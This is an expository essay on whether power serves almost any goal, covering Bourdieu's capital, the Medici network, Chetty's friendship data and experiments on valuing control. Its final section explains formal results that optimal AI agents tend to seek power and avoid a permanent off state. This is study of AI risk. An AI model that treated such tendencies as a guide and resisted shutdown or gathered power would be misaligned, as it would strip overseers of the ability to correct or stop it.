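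Money buys some things immediately, but others are available only through relationships that a person has kept up for years, apparently for their own sake. Someone who needs such a favour tomorrow can't get it by starting a friendship today. Money also pays for tutors, but the student still has to do the learning. A rich person can buy a machine without knowing how to operate it, but then has to find someone who does.

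Bourdieu adds that the better people disguise an exchange, the more likely they are to lose by it. A man who offers an official cash will usually get a definite answer. If he invites the official to dinner for ten years instead, neither has to admit that anything is for sale, but the official may accept the dinners and do nothing in return. Educational qualifications make the exchange rate between learning and money more definite, because employers can compare holders and substitute one for another. But the rate can still change, and a degree is worth less than a student expected if many others have earned one by the time she graduates.

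Losses build up over a series of exchanges. Suppose every kind of capital could be measured in the same unit, and 70% survived each exchange. A father turns money into schooling for his daughter, her schooling into connections, and her connections into a post. After these three exchanges, about 34% of what he started with is left (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). So money could be converted into almost anything and still be a poor way to get many things.

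Bourdieu went further and proposed something like the conservation of energy, in which every gain in one area requires an equal amount of labour time in another. He concluded that the idea of waste is meaningless. This makes the law very hard to test, since an evening with a patron counts as an investment whether or not anything comes of it. His observations about delay and ingratitude don't depend on the law. A critical review on the website Ethical Politics objects that he never says what stays the same when one kind of capital turns into another. It also quotes him as saying that sections of the ruling class fight over the exchange rate itself. Lawyers want offices to go to people with law degrees, while landowners want them to go to people with land. If the rate is contested in this way, nobody can say how much land a degree is worth without taking a side.

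According to Wiley-VCH's description of Pierre Bourdieu's lectures *Forms of Capital*, Bourdieu held that economic and cultural capital are effective in every *field*, meaning every area of social life with its own stakes. The description adds that capital exists only in relation to the fields where people use it. These claims are compatible, but together they support something weaker than the idea of a general stock of power. Money may help everywhere, but in such different ways in a law court and a monastery that no single figure describes how much power its owner has.

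### Sources of power that don't convert

Baldwin argued in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) that political resources are far less fungible than money. A house and a cow can be compared by price, but no common unit exists for a fleet, an alliance and a good name. The philosopher Torsten Menge, in *The role of power in social explanation* (2018), cites Baldwin's example that a state needs very different resources to deter a nuclear attack than to change another country's trade policy. Baldwin compared listing a state's resources without saying what it is trying to do to judging a hand of cards without knowing the game. He thought that a strong state that loses a war may simply have had the wrong resources for that war, though people often say it lacked the skill or the will to use its power.

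The political scientist Robert Art replied in 1996 that military force is more fungible than Baldwin allowed, because a state that protects its allies can ask for economic concessions in return. But this works only while the allies feel threatened and have nobody else to protect them. So a fleet may help a great deal in trade talks with one neighbour and not at all in talks with another, which is roughly Baldwin's point.

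Some exchanges fail because a society forbids them. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Michael Walzer listed fourteen things that money is not supposed to buy in the United States, including votes, public offices, verdicts, prizes and friendship. He thought people can accept large inequalities in one kind of good if its owners can't use it to take over all the others. A society can therefore partly decide how many different ends a source of power can serve.

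How well such a ban works depends on what it protects. A bribed juror can deliver a real acquittal, so the law has to catch him, but no law is needed to stop people buying friendship, because someone who is there for the money isn't a friend. In one of Walzer's examples, a man drafted in 1863, during the American Civil War, could pay $300 to stay at home. Congress withdrew this option from most men the next year, after widespread protest, but they could still hire substitutes, so the rich could still avoid service, though at a less predictable price.

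People often get around a ban by using a slower, less direct method. A candidate who is barred from buying votes, for example, can buy a newspaper to influence voters. Bourdieu similarly observed that the more the law hinders parents from handing privileges directly to their children, the more they rely on expensive schooling. Schooling conceals the transfer better but fails more often, because a child can do badly in her exams. Blocking an exchange therefore seems to reduce what money can do without eliminating it.

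### How the Medici used their connections

Renaissance Florentines knew that connections, such as a friend who understood the tax system, could be worth money. *Patronage, Citizenship, and the Stalled Emergence of the Modern State* (2005) describes a letter from Donato, a prominent man who was not especially rich, to a younger and richer neighbour, Riccardo del Bene. Donato hoped that Riccardo would help keep his taxes down, and he made his finances sound as bleak as he could. Giovanni Morelli, who wrote a memoir for his heirs at about the same time, urged them to hide their wealth, since money that the neighbours could see was a liability.

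Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, asked how the Medici family used its connections to take control of Florence. They identified 215 politically important families and recorded nine kinds of tie among them, including marriages, trade, partnerships, loans and friendship. Most of this data came from a book by the historian Dale Kent, which gave at least one marriage or economic tie for 92 of the families. In 1434 the Medici party defeated the oligarchs, a party of established families that had about the same amount of money.

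| | Medici party | Oligarchs |
|---|---|---|
| **Families** | 42 | 41 |
| **Median family wealth in 1427, in florins** | 20,874 | 21,053 |
| **Median year in which a family first sat on the city council** | 1318–19 | 1289 |
| **Concentration of marriage ties** | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| **Concentration of economic ties** | 0.43 | 0.20 |

The last two rows can range from 0, if no family was more of a go-between than any other, to 1, if every route between two families ran through the same third family. In the Medici party, most routes ran through the Medici. They usually married into old families from other parts of Florence and did business with newer families close to home. Within their own quarter of the city, they had 14% of their marriages and 59% of their economic ties, compared with 36% and 31% for four of the grandest rival families. The old and new families despised each other and seldom met,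 so only the Medici held them together. Supporters with few other connections also had good reason to stay loyal, as the sociologist Richard Emerson's theory of dependence would predict.

The oligarchs had more ties to one another than the Medici's supporters did, but these ties were little use to them in the final confrontation. Their leader, Rinaldo Albizzi, told his allies to bring their troops to a piazza so they could seize the government. Only some came, and after seeing who else was there and talking it over, they began to drift away. The Medici's supporters quickly turned out to defend the city hall, even though Cosimo de' Medici, the head of the family, was in exile in Venice.

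Yet the same dense network had served the oligarchs well for decades. After wool workers revolted in 1378, it helped the oligarchs keep families who had sided with the workers out of good marriages, because anyone tempted to marry into those families had in-laws who would object. So a family's social capital can't be ranked on a single scale, because many overlapping ties were good for excluding people, while a few separate ties were better for getting people to act together quickly.

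Padgett and Ansell call Cosimo's use of his position *robust action*. He kept his aims unreadable so that many lines of action stayed open to him. He hardly ever spoke in public and held office only briefly, including three two-month terms in the city's highest post. He would answer a petitioner with little more than "Yes my son, I shall look into that." The newer families could believe he was their champion while his aristocratic in-laws believed he was only using those families, and neither group trusted the other enough to compare what they knew. Petitioners tried to guess what would please him and did it, while his opponents couldn't tell which of his plans to obstruct.

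Like Kreps's diner, Cosimo kept many options open because he didn't know what he would need, but he also gained because nobody else knew what he would choose. Schelling's house buyer instead gave up an option and made sure the seller knew it. The buyer wanted one particular house and faced one seller. Cosimo faced wars, tax crises and a government whose members changed by lottery every two months, so committing himself to one demand would have been much riskier. Padgett and Ansell add that robust action would not work for just anyone. It worked for Cosimo because people had to bring their requests to him.

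On their account, Cosimo didn't design this position. The oligarchs had left certain old families with hardly anyone to marry except one another, and the Medici married into them. When ruinous war taxes in the 1420s and 1430s drove newer families to look for patrons, most of the old families turned them away. The Medici were well placed to accept them, and realised only late how useful the resulting party could be. If this is right, Cosimo had the means to take over the state before he intended to.

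Cosimo's money mattered too, though it would not have been enough by itself. The Alberti had been the pope's bankers before the Medici, and they were banished anyway. During the wars, Cosimo lent heavily to the city at good rates of interest. The loans brought him a year on the board that managed such debts, and a reputation for having saved Florence from financial ruin. Shortly before his rivals exiled him, he moved much of his wealth abroad and used it to win support in Venice. A few of the oligarchs were nearly as rich, but more of their wealth was in forms they couldn't easily move or lend.

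Padgett and Ansell found that 93% of the families whose main links to the elite ran through the Medici joined the Medici party. This figure may be somewhat too high, because Kent identified the party's members mainly from letters to and from the Medici, and families with close ties to them were more likely to write. The 92 families studied also include too few that stayed neutral. A bigger difficulty is that Cosimo won, while other Florentines may have been just as evasive but failed, leaving historians little reason to study them. Padgett and Ansell also conclude that Cosimo had no overall aim ranking his interests as banker, father and politician, but a man who hid a single aim well would have left much the same record.

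### Friendship and income

Raj Chetty and colleagues (2022) studied relationships on a much larger scale in *Social Capital I: Measurement and Associations with Economic Mobility*. They used data on 21 billion Facebook friendships and a sample of more than 70 million American users aged 25 to 44. For each area, they measured how many better-off friends poorer people had, how often people's friends were also friends with each other, and how active people were in voluntary groups. They compared these measures with how much children from low-income families later earned.

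Chetty and colleagues found that the number of better-off friends people have, which they call *economic connectedness*, was one of the strongest known predictors of upward mobility. Its correlation with mobility across counties was about 0.65. Their other measures predicted mobility only weakly. They estimated that poorer children would earn about 20% more as adults if they grew up in counties with the level of connectedness that the average child of better-off parents has.

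That estimate assumes that connectedness, or something that always comes with it, causes the higher incomes. Some of the evidence supports this. Earlier research compared children who moved between counties at different ages and found that the longer they spent in certain counties, the more they later earned. Connectedness also predicts these effects of place, so the correlation doesn't arise merely because more promising families live in well-connected counties.

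But this doesn't show that the friendships themselves make a county a good place to grow up. A county where rich and poor children become friends may also have better schools, or employers who are more willing to take a chance on people. Chetty and colleagues allowed for average income, segregation and some other differences, but they couldn't allow for every difference between counties.

Their companion paper, *Social Capital II: Determinants of Economic Connectedness*, comes closer to an experiment. It compares successive year groups at the same high school, where the share of better-off students varies more or less by accident. In schools where students mixed fairly readily, poorer students in years with a larger share made more better-off friends. This is good evidence that meeting better-off people causes friendships with them. The paper doesn't measure how those friendships affected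 anyone's income, so the 20% remains the least secure of the findings.

The weak results for close-knit networks may reflect Chetty and colleagues' choice of income as the outcome. Friends who all know each other may not help anyone find a better job, but they may be well suited to bringing in a harvest or looking after someone who is ill. A study of who gets visitors in hospital might rank the same counties quite differently.

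### How far a good name travels

Paul Resnick and colleagues tested the value of a seller's reputation in an experiment, reported in *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006). An established dealer in vintage postcards, who had an excellent record on the auction site, sold matched lots, some under his usual name and some under new names with almost no history. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for lots under the established name, or about $4 on a $50 lot. In a smaller experiment, one or two complaints against a new seller made no detectable difference to what buyers would pay.

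The same man sold comparable postcards under all the names, so the difference can't have come from his honesty or the quality of his stock. He had earned the good record himself, but even on the same site, it helped him only when buyers could connect it with the account he was using.

The experiment wasn't designed to test whether a reputation earned in one market helps in another. It would help only if people in the second market knew about it and thought it relevant. Stamp collectors might well trust a man who describes postcards honestly, but hospital patients would want other evidence before trusting him.

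In Florence, a bad reputation affected much more of a person's life. Padgett and Ansell report that hardly anyone would marry the men of the Alberti family after the oligarchs banished them. Morelli, who had married an Alberti, complained that the marriage had damaged his political career and exposed him to crushing taxes for twenty years. Political disgrace thus affected both marriage prospects and taxes, as one would expect in a city where the same few hundred families governed, traded and arranged each other's marriages. Buyers on eBay, by contrast, usually know only what the screen shows about a seller. Whether a reputation carries over from one setting to another may therefore depend less on the reputation itself than on whether the same people are present in both, although two such different cases can only suggest this.

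A reputation can also help and harm the same people at different times. Salvestro de' Medici was a hero to the workers who revolted in 1378. In 1393, according to Machiavelli, a crowd asked his relative Vieri to lead another revolt in Salvestro's name, and Vieri talked them into going home. The Medici spent years trying to live down their radical past so that the oligarchs would accept them. When the newer families needed a patron in the 1420s, the same past made the Medici an obvious choice.

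### Does any source of power work everywhere?

Menge thinks cases like these have too little in common for a general theory of power. Such a theory would have to identify what he calls a stable causal capacity, something that tends to have the same effect in a wide range of conditions. Aspirin, for example, tends to relieve headaches in both Florence and Chicago, even if loud music sometimes cancels its effect. Menge asks whether anything similar gives people influence over what others do, and he considers three candidates.

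One is force, which generally can achieve very little by itself beyond what happens on the spot. A robber with a gun can take a wallet and make her victim sign over his house, but she won't get the house unless officials and neighbours treat the signature as valid. Anyone who rules by force also needs other people to carry out their orders.

Menge argues that resources can't ultimately explain why other people act in certain ways either, because having a resource already means that they will. To have reliable use of a field or a warehouse, a person needs others to leave it alone and often to work in it. Money depends on a whole financial system.

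That leaves collective acceptance, the idea that a person has power because others accept her directions. If they do so only because she controls what they believe, she must already have had some other power over them. If they do so for good reasons of their own, those reasons can change. Menge imagines an employee-owned company where the workers have chosen a manager to assign the work. The manager may lose her authority if they stop caring about the company or get better offers elsewhere.

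Menge admits he hasn't ruled out some combination of the three, and he allows for more limited theories that hold within a particular kind of society. His argument about force seems right, and the Medici are a good example of his point about resources. The Alberti had a similar bank, but their fellow citizens responded to it differently.

However, a source of power can depend on particular conditions and still serve many goals while those conditions last. In Florence in 1430, a florin could go towards a dowry, an altarpiece or a bribe, even though it would have bought nothing on a desert island. Menge's argument is therefore a much better objection to the claim that some source of power works everywhere than to the claim that some sources serve almost any purpose here and now. The argument does matter to someone who doesn't know what conditions she will face, since she would be unwise to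 keep all her power in a form that depends on one bank or one patron. It matters less for sources such as health, which help a person do things without anyone else's cooperation.

The field studies support the limited claim that money, connections and a good reputation each helped people get more than one thing, or one thing, such as income, that is useful for getting many others. But the researchers chose to measure control of a city, earnings and the price of postcards, which are outcomes that sources of power might be expected to help with. None of the studies compared people whose final goals were known to differ. A direct test would give the same sum of money, or the same introductions, to people with different goals, including some who wanted to become monks, and record how far each person got toward their goal.

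## Experiments with people: what they count as power and why they want it

An experimenter can pay everyone for the same thing and vary only what each person is able to do, whereas a historian cannot give two Florentine families the same aims but different connections. But almost everyone in these experiments is playing for small sums of money, so the results reveal little about how well power serves people with very different goals, such as monks. The experiments are more useful for finding out what people mean when they call someone powerful, and whether people want power only for what it brings them.

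### Who seems more powerful?

Okoroafor, Saxe and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering an Intuitive Psychology of Power*, studied how people judge which of two players has more power, using 30 economic games and three experiments. They compared people's judgments with three formal models:

- *Relative expected utility* is the difference between the resources the two players can expect to get.
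- *Relative control over resources* is the difference in how far each player controls what the other gets.
- *Relative choice* is the difference in how many options they have.

Two invented games show how these can disagree.

| Game | More expected resources | More control over the other's resources | More options |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann gets £8 and decides nothing. Bill keeps one of four envelopes, marked £1, £2, £3 and £4.** | Ann | Neither | Bill |
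| **Ann gets £5 and decides whether Bill gets £3 or £9. She is equally likely to do either.** | Bill | Ann | Ann |

A combination of relative expected utility and relative choice predicted people's judgments best. In the first game, Ann's money would therefore count towards her power, and Bill's envelopes towards his.

So the ordinary concept of power seems to mix two things that philosophers have tried to separate. Russell defined power by the results a person achieves, and Morriss by what she could do if she chose. Barry would say that Ann is merely lucky, since she gets her £8 without doing anything. Participants apparently counted good luck as power to some extent, or took a high payoff as a sign of power. Inferring power from payoffs would be a sensible rule of thumb outside the laboratory, where someone who always does well usually has some control over events.

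It is more surprising that control over the other player's resources was not part of the best combination, because this control is the closest of the three to power-over. But a player with more options often has more say over what the other gets, as Ann does in the second game, so the number of options may have partly measured this control. The games also gave both players resources that each presumably wanted more of, so they could not test whether people would judge Bill powerful if they had no idea what he wanted.

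Children also seem to connect how a group makes decisions with how it shares resources. *Intuitive Sociology* (Thomas, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) told children aged 6 to 8 about groups in which one member made all the decisions and groups that decided together. The children guessed that members who shared the decisions would also share resources.

### Depending on someone else

Richard Emerson, whose theory fits the loyalty of the Medici's less well-connected supporters, based power on what other people need. His principle, in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), is that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

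P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B depends more on A the more she wants something that A controls, and less the more easily she can get it elsewhere. The only doctor in a village has great power over a patient in pain, but less if a second doctor moves in. Guinote (2017), in *How Power Affects People*, explains that some researchers prefer to define power as control over valued outcomes because definitions based on influence, such as Dahl's, confuse what someone controls with how willing others are to comply.

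On Emerson's principle, A's power over B depends on what B wants but not on what A wants. When the prisoner stopped wanting to see his daughter, the guards lost one source of power over him. So we can't tell how much power the guards have without knowing something about the prisoners' goals.

Karen Cook and Emerson tested the theory in *Power, Equity and Commitment in Exchange Networks* (1978). They had groups of four people bargain over how to divide the profit from trades. In some groups, everyone had equally good trading partners. In others, one person could make valuable trades with all three of the others, while those three could make only much less valuable trades with each other. The person in the favoured position came to earn more, even though she didn't know her position was special, because she only had to keep accepting the best offer.

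Cook and Emerson also found that people took less advantage of a strong position when they knew how unequal the profits were, and that some kept trading with a familiar partner instead of looking for a better offer. So although the network determined what people could get, their sense of fairness and their loyalties affected how much of it they took.

In 1983, with Mary Gillmore and Toshio Yamagishi, they studied five people whose valuable trades formed a line. Call them Ada, Ben, Cal, Dot and Eve, and suppose that each can trade with only one neighbour per round. At most two pairs can trade, so somebody has to miss out:

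| Pairs that trade | Who misses out |
|---|---|
| **Ada and Ben, Cal and Dot** | Eve |
| **Ada and Ben, Dot and Eve** | Cal |
| **Ben and Cal, Dot and Eve** | Ada |

Ben and Dot trade in every row, so the other three have to compete for them by offering better terms. As expected, people in Ben's and Dot's positions did better in the experiment than the person in Cal's position in the middle. Yet Cal is on more of the routes between other people than anyone else is, and Padgett and Ansell used this measure to show the central position of the Medici.

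The difference is probably that one trade ruled out another in the experiment. A Florentine family that married into one house could still do business with a second, and could use each connection to help with the other. So to tell who is powerful, we need to know what the connections are for as well as who has them. The experiments also measured power by profit, so they support Emerson's account for people who want money. His own principle implies that the same network would give Ben no such power over someone who didn't want money.

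### Paying to decide for oneself

People often want power for what they can get with it. To find out whether they also want it for its own sake, an experimenter has to measure how much making a decision is worth to someone because of its results, and then see whether she will pay more than that to make it.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed a method for measuring how much people value the right to decide for its own sake. One player, the principal, could make a decision herself or delegate it to another, the agent. Whoever decided could raise the chance of success by making more effort, at a cost. The principal stated the minimum effort the agent would have to make for her to delegate. At that minimum, she should have been indifferent between deciding and delegating.

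Each arrangement gave the principal a lottery over payments. Later in the experiment, she priced the same two lotteries without any decision right attached. Suppose she values the lottery from delegating at £11 and the one from keeping control at £9.50. If she cared only about money, the two prices would be equal, so she must have valued deciding for herself at £1.50. Her attitude to risk can't explain the difference, because it affects both prices.

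Bartling and colleagues found that the large majority of participants valued decision rights for more than what those rights helped them get. This is stronger evidence than a survey in which people say they like being in charge, because these participants gave up money. But someone used to haggling might name a higher minimum effort than she needs, and this method would count that as a taste for control.

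*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012) used a simpler choice. Its 108 participants came from a pool of mostly University of Delaware students. In the main version, each participant looked briefly at questions from her own quiz and a partner's, and estimated her own and her partner's chances of answering correctly. She then chose between two bets that each paid $20, one if she got a certain question right and the other if her partner got a different question right. If she gave herself a 50% chance and her partner 55%, betting on herself would cost her $1 in expected earnings.

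Participants bet on themselves 59.9% of the time. They would have done so 56.3% of the time if they had always taken the bet they thought more likely to pay, and 50% of the time if their beliefs had also been accurate. Overconfidence therefore explains about two thirds of the excess over 50%, and Owens and colleagues attribute the rest to a preference for control. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) originally reported a wider gap, 64.9% against 56.4%.

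The average participant gave up an estimated 8% to 15% of expected earnings from the bets to keep control. In the 2012 version, this came to between $0.62 and $1.19 per choice. But participants differed widely. By the stricter of the two methods, 18 of the 69 people who chose consistently would pay to rely on themselves, 6 would pay to avoid it, and 45 would do neither.

The true premium may be higher because of how the experiment measured participants' beliefs. A computer drew a random probability. If a participant's stated chance of answering correctly was higher, her payment depended on her own answer. Otherwise, she got a lottery that paid out with the random probability. Under this rule, someone who cares only about money should be honest, but someone who would rather rely on herself than on a lottery has a reason to exaggerate her chances. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*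 measured this exaggeration in an experiment and found that people stated chances 18% higher than they believed because they wanted control. If Owens's participants did the same, some of their apparent overconfidence was a preference for control.

### What kind of control?

A participant who bets on her own quiz answer gets an outcome that depends on what she does. Both bets pay $20 or nothing, so she gains no new results to choose from, and she doesn't gain any power over her partner either.

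*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) tried to separate three possible motives, the desires for independence from other people, for power, and for self-reliance, in experiments in France and Japan. Participants in both countries again valued control for its own sake, but only self-reliance had a significant effect. This fits the finding about exaggerated chances, where people chose between relying on themselves and a lottery, with no other person involved.

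*Don't patronize me!* suggests a related motive, which it calls a preference for authorship. It cites research in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could slightly affect the result. A small adjustment would give them little control, but it would make the prediction partly their own.

These results count against the idea that people generally want to dominate others, at least in the laboratory. But they don't show that people want general-purpose means for their own sake. Unlike savings, self-reliance can make a person less able to get what she wants, as when she bets on herself rather than on a partner who is better at the quiz.

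### Keeping doors open

In Kreps's theory, it makes sense to give something up to keep an option only if one might later want it. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, tested whether people give up more than this theory justifies. In their computer game, three doors each led to a room where every click earned a random sum. A player had a fixed number of clicks, usually 100, and used one up whenever she moved to a different room. In one version, the doors were always available. In the other, a door shrank whenever she clicked elsewhere and disappeared after 15 such clicks, unless she clicked on it to restore its full size.

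In the first experiment, with 157 people, players changed rooms an average of 7.47 times when the doors stayed open and 16.70 times when doors could disappear. All three rooms paid the same on average, so a player would have earned most by staying in one. Players gave up 8% of the possible earnings when the doors stayed open and 14% when doors could disappear. They had to explore the rooms to find out what each paid, so these losses aren't evidence of a mistake.

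In a second experiment, with 105 people, Shin and Ariely told some players that the average payments were equal and let others practise first. The threat of losing a door still made both groups switch more. Across all the groups, players under this threat also more often clicked once in another room and went straight back, which used three clicks and gave them very little information.

In a third experiment, with 86 people, some players had to pay 3¢ as well as a click for each switch, and the threat again increased switching. The fee raised the cost of a switch by less than a third, because a click in this experiment was worth 10¢ on average according to Shin and Ariely's table of payments, though they say the fee doubled the cost. People therefore ignored a modest extra charge, which is less impressive than ignoring a doubled cost.

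The last experiment, with 91 people, was the most informative about their motives. The rooms now paid different amounts on average, and some players could bring back a door after it disappeared.

| What happened to unused doors | Average number of switches |
|---|---|
| **They stayed open** | 6.06 |
| **They disappeared permanently** | 12.76 |
| **They disappeared, but players could restore them free** | 10.38 |
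| **They disappeared, and restoring one cost 6¢** | 13.00 |
| **They disappeared, and restoring one cost 30¢** | 12.12 |

A player who could restore a door for free had just as much flexibility as one whose doors stayed open. Someone who valued options only for their possible use would therefore have behaved the same way in both cases. The players switched much more when doors could disappear, which suggests that they disliked losing a door even when they could get it back. Shin and Ariely conclude that aversion to loss explains the behaviour better than a desire for flexibility. But the groups averaged fewer than twenty people, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect of flexibility.

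So people do not always keep options because they have judged them useful. If the young woman in the introductory example kept taking chemistry classes every year, long after deciding to farm, because she feared losing the chance to be a doctor, she would be behaving much like the players in the door game.

### Freedom from other people

The psychologist Joris Lammers and colleagues asked whether people want powerful positions to influence others or to be free from others' influence. They reported nine studies from Europe, the United States and India. People who experienced power as autonomy wanted more power, while experiencing it as influence over others did not predict wanting more. Gaining autonomy also satisfied the desire for power, but gaining influence did not.

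The second finding, that people want authority over others less once they are given autonomy, suggests that many people want authority mainly to stop others telling them what to do. If they wanted it for its own sake, autonomy shouldn't make them want it less. They seem to be like Kavka's moderates, who seek power over others to protect what they have. The finding also suggests that the desire for power can be satisfied, whereas Hobbes thought it ended only in death. But Hobbes had in mind people who could lose their power at any time, and an experiment that simply grants someone autonomy leaves out that danger.

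Some evidence indicates that power over others and personal choice can replace each other, as Pratto's account would suggest. The Association for Psychological Science's *We’ve Got to Have It Under Control* describes research in which people who had either one wanted the other less. In one experiment, people who had imagined being powerless preferred a shop with fifteen versions of a product to one with fewer. But imagining powerlessness is much milder than being unable to leave a bad job, and other experiments create power in similarly mild ways. Guinote describes one in which the powerful participants were those who believed their opinions would count for 30% of the decision about internship applicants.

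### An end in itself, or a habit?

When economists call the value of a decision right *intrinsic*, they mean that people pay more for it than its results in the experiment are worth. This doesn't prove that control is one of people's final goals. Outside the laboratory, people who hand over decisions may later find that they can't get them back, or that the person now deciding has different interests. Someone who has learned from this to keep control might do so even in a game where it brings no advantage, just as someone used to locking her car might lock it on an island with no thieves.

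Letting people play the same game many times could help distinguish a habit from a final goal. A habit should weaken if they learned that control was worthless in that game. Shin and Ariely's players switched less towards the end of the first game, but the threat of losing doors still affected their last ten clicks. This is some evidence against a habit that people drop as soon as they see it gains them nothing, but 100 clicks are few compared with a lifetime of experience.

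People can also want something useful without wanting it because it is useful. Shin and Ariely mention a 1975 study which found that even pigeons have a desire for flexibility. A pigeon probably doesn't work out what it might need later. It may simply like having a choice because that liking helped its ancestors survive. People might similarly want control for its own sake because control has usually been useful.

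The amounts at stake make it hard to say how strong this want is. Owens's participants were willing to give up about a dollar for control of a $20 bet, but when they thought one bet was more than 20 percentage points more likely to pay, they almost always took it. That suggests most people would not accept a large loss just to rely on themselves. But depending on a landlord or a husband for years is much more unpleasant than depending on a stranger for one quiz answer, so people might give up far more to escape it. Also, most participants in the betting and door games were on or near a university campus, and few of them can have spent much of their lives under someone else's orders.

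The two kinds of wanting also differ in how far they generalise. Anyone with a crop and dangerous neighbours has the same reason as Hobbes's farmer to build a wall. A taste for control gives a reason only to people who have it, and not everyone does. Six of Owens's participants would have paid to let their partner answer instead.

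## What can be proved about agents whose goals are unknown

Experimenters can test people to find out who has a taste for control, but AI researchers want to predict the behaviour of agents that nobody has built yet, so they can't watch what those agents choose or ask them what they want. However, a resource can be useful to an agent that doesn't value it for its own sake, and in principle someone could work out on paper how many different goals it would serve. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued informally that survival and resources would help an agent with almost any goal. Later researchers tried to prove this, which required them to define "almost any goal" mathematically.

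### Drawing a goal at random

The usual method is to treat the agent's goal as randomly drawn. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, A, B and C, and the agent's utility function assigns each a number between 0 and 1. A theorist who knows nothing about the agent might draw the three numbers independently, with every value equally likely. One draw might be 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, which describes an agent that prefers A, then C, then B. The theorist works out what the agent would do under each possible draw. If the agent must choose between two doors and would take the left one under most draws, the theorist predicts that an agent with unknown goals will probably go left.

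Drawing the numbers in this way assumes more than ignorance. With 1,000 outcomes, about 100 will have utilities above 0.9, so the method almost never produces an agent that wants exactly one thing and cares about nothing else. Tarsney tries to assume less. He allows any way of drawing utility functions that meets three conditions:

- It favours no outcome in advance, so exchanging the utilities of two outcomes always gives an equally likely function.
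- It rules out no range of utility functions, however odd.
- It gives no probability to agents that are indifferent between all outcomes.

Tarsney also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, is certain that its utilities will not change, and chooses at random when two options tie. So his agent is more like the niece who had made up her mind and told nobody than like the young woman who had yet to find out whether she wanted medicine, a farm or the monastery. The theorist, like the niece's uncle, doesn't know what the agent wants.

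### Turner's definition of POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power for an agent that moves step by step between a finite number of *states*. A *reward function* R gives each state a number, and the agent collects that number on every step it spends there. Later rewards count for less, so a reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. V\*(s, γ) is the total that the best possible plan would collect starting from state s. The POWER of the state is then

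POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The average covers all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by their probabilities. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s, so its choices cannot affect that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total to the scale of a single step's reward. Without it, the total would usually grow indefinitely as γ approached 1.

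Suppose γ is 0.9, the agent's present state has a reward of 0.2, and it can move to an end state with a reward of 0.7 and stay there forever. It will collect 0.2 now and 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 6.3 later, for a total of 6.5. Subtracting 0.2 and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 0.7. So if the agent's only options are end states one step away, POWER is the average reward of the best one. When each reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the best of k end states has an average reward of k/(k + 1).

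| End states within reach | POWER |
|---|---|
| **1** | 1/2 |
| **2** | 2/3 |
| **3** | 3/4 |
| **9** | 9/10 |

Each extra option adds less than the one before. The first row may be surprising, because an agent with only one end state within reach has no choice at all, yet its POWER is 1/2. In Barry's terms, that half is luck. POWER adds luck and decisiveness together, so someone who wants to measure only the agent's influence has to subtract what it would have received anyway. (Empowerment is 0 bits in the same case.)

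POWER also assumes that the agent finds the best plan. Turner and colleagues point out that by this standard, a person choosing a lottery ticket has the power to win, since one of the tickets she could choose would win. They describe two rooms with an enormous number of buttons. In the left room, half the buttons lead to one end state and half to another. In the right room, one button leads to a first end state, one to a second, and all the others to a third. The right room has more POWER because it offers three end states, but an agent that learns by trying buttons will almost never find the two that have only one button each. They therefore define another version of POWER, based on the best plan the agent knows about. By that version, an agent that has tried only a few buttons has more power in the left room.

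POWER is a kind of power-to. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when an agent that seeks POWER will tend to disempower others.

### What "most" goals means

Whether one state has more POWER than another depends on which rewards are likely. If an agent were certain to want only to be switched off, the off state would have the maximum possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore make claims about *most* reward functions, and define "most" by counting.

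Suppose a left-hand door leads to end state A, and a right-hand door leads to a choice between B and C. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to the three end states. The left-hand door is better in the two where A gets the 3, and the right-hand door is better in the other four.

Whatever the three rewards are, at least as many assignments favour the right-hand door as the left. If an assignment makes the left-hand door better, swapping the rewards of A and B makes the right-hand door better, because B then has the highest reward. This swap pairs each assignment that favours the left with a different one that favours the right.

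The general theorem uses the same argument. State s counts as offering more options than state t if the futures an agent can choose from s include a relabelled copy of those it can choose from t. (The copy can leave out any future that is not the single best one for any rewards.) Exchanging rewards between states in every possible way turns any reward function, or any probability distribution over reward functions, into a set of variants. At every discount rate, at least as many variants give s more POWER than t as give t more POWER than s. The two counts can be equal, but if s also offers a future that the copy lacks and that is the single best one for some rewards, the count for s is strictly larger in some cases.

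A related theorem covers agents that care only about their average reward over an unlimited future. If such an agent acts optimally, it tends to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run possibilities. In Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of other situations. So avoiding the ghosts is best for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score.

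Turner and colleagues draw the same conclusion about shutdown when it is a state the agent can never leave. If an agent could reach the off state and 999 other end states, and their rewards were drawn independently from the same distribution, the off state would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the best. The theorem implies that a robot will tend not to stay forever in the middle of a certain room, but it may well pass through on its way elsewhere.

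Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later showed that perfect planning isn't needed. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers any procedure that can be redirected from one outcome to another by changing a setting. One example is a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It has no goals in any ordinary sense, but it picks B at five of its six settings. The theorem doesn't cover a procedure that picks A at every setting. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner adds that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking rises with the amount of power at stake.

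### More POWER, chosen less often

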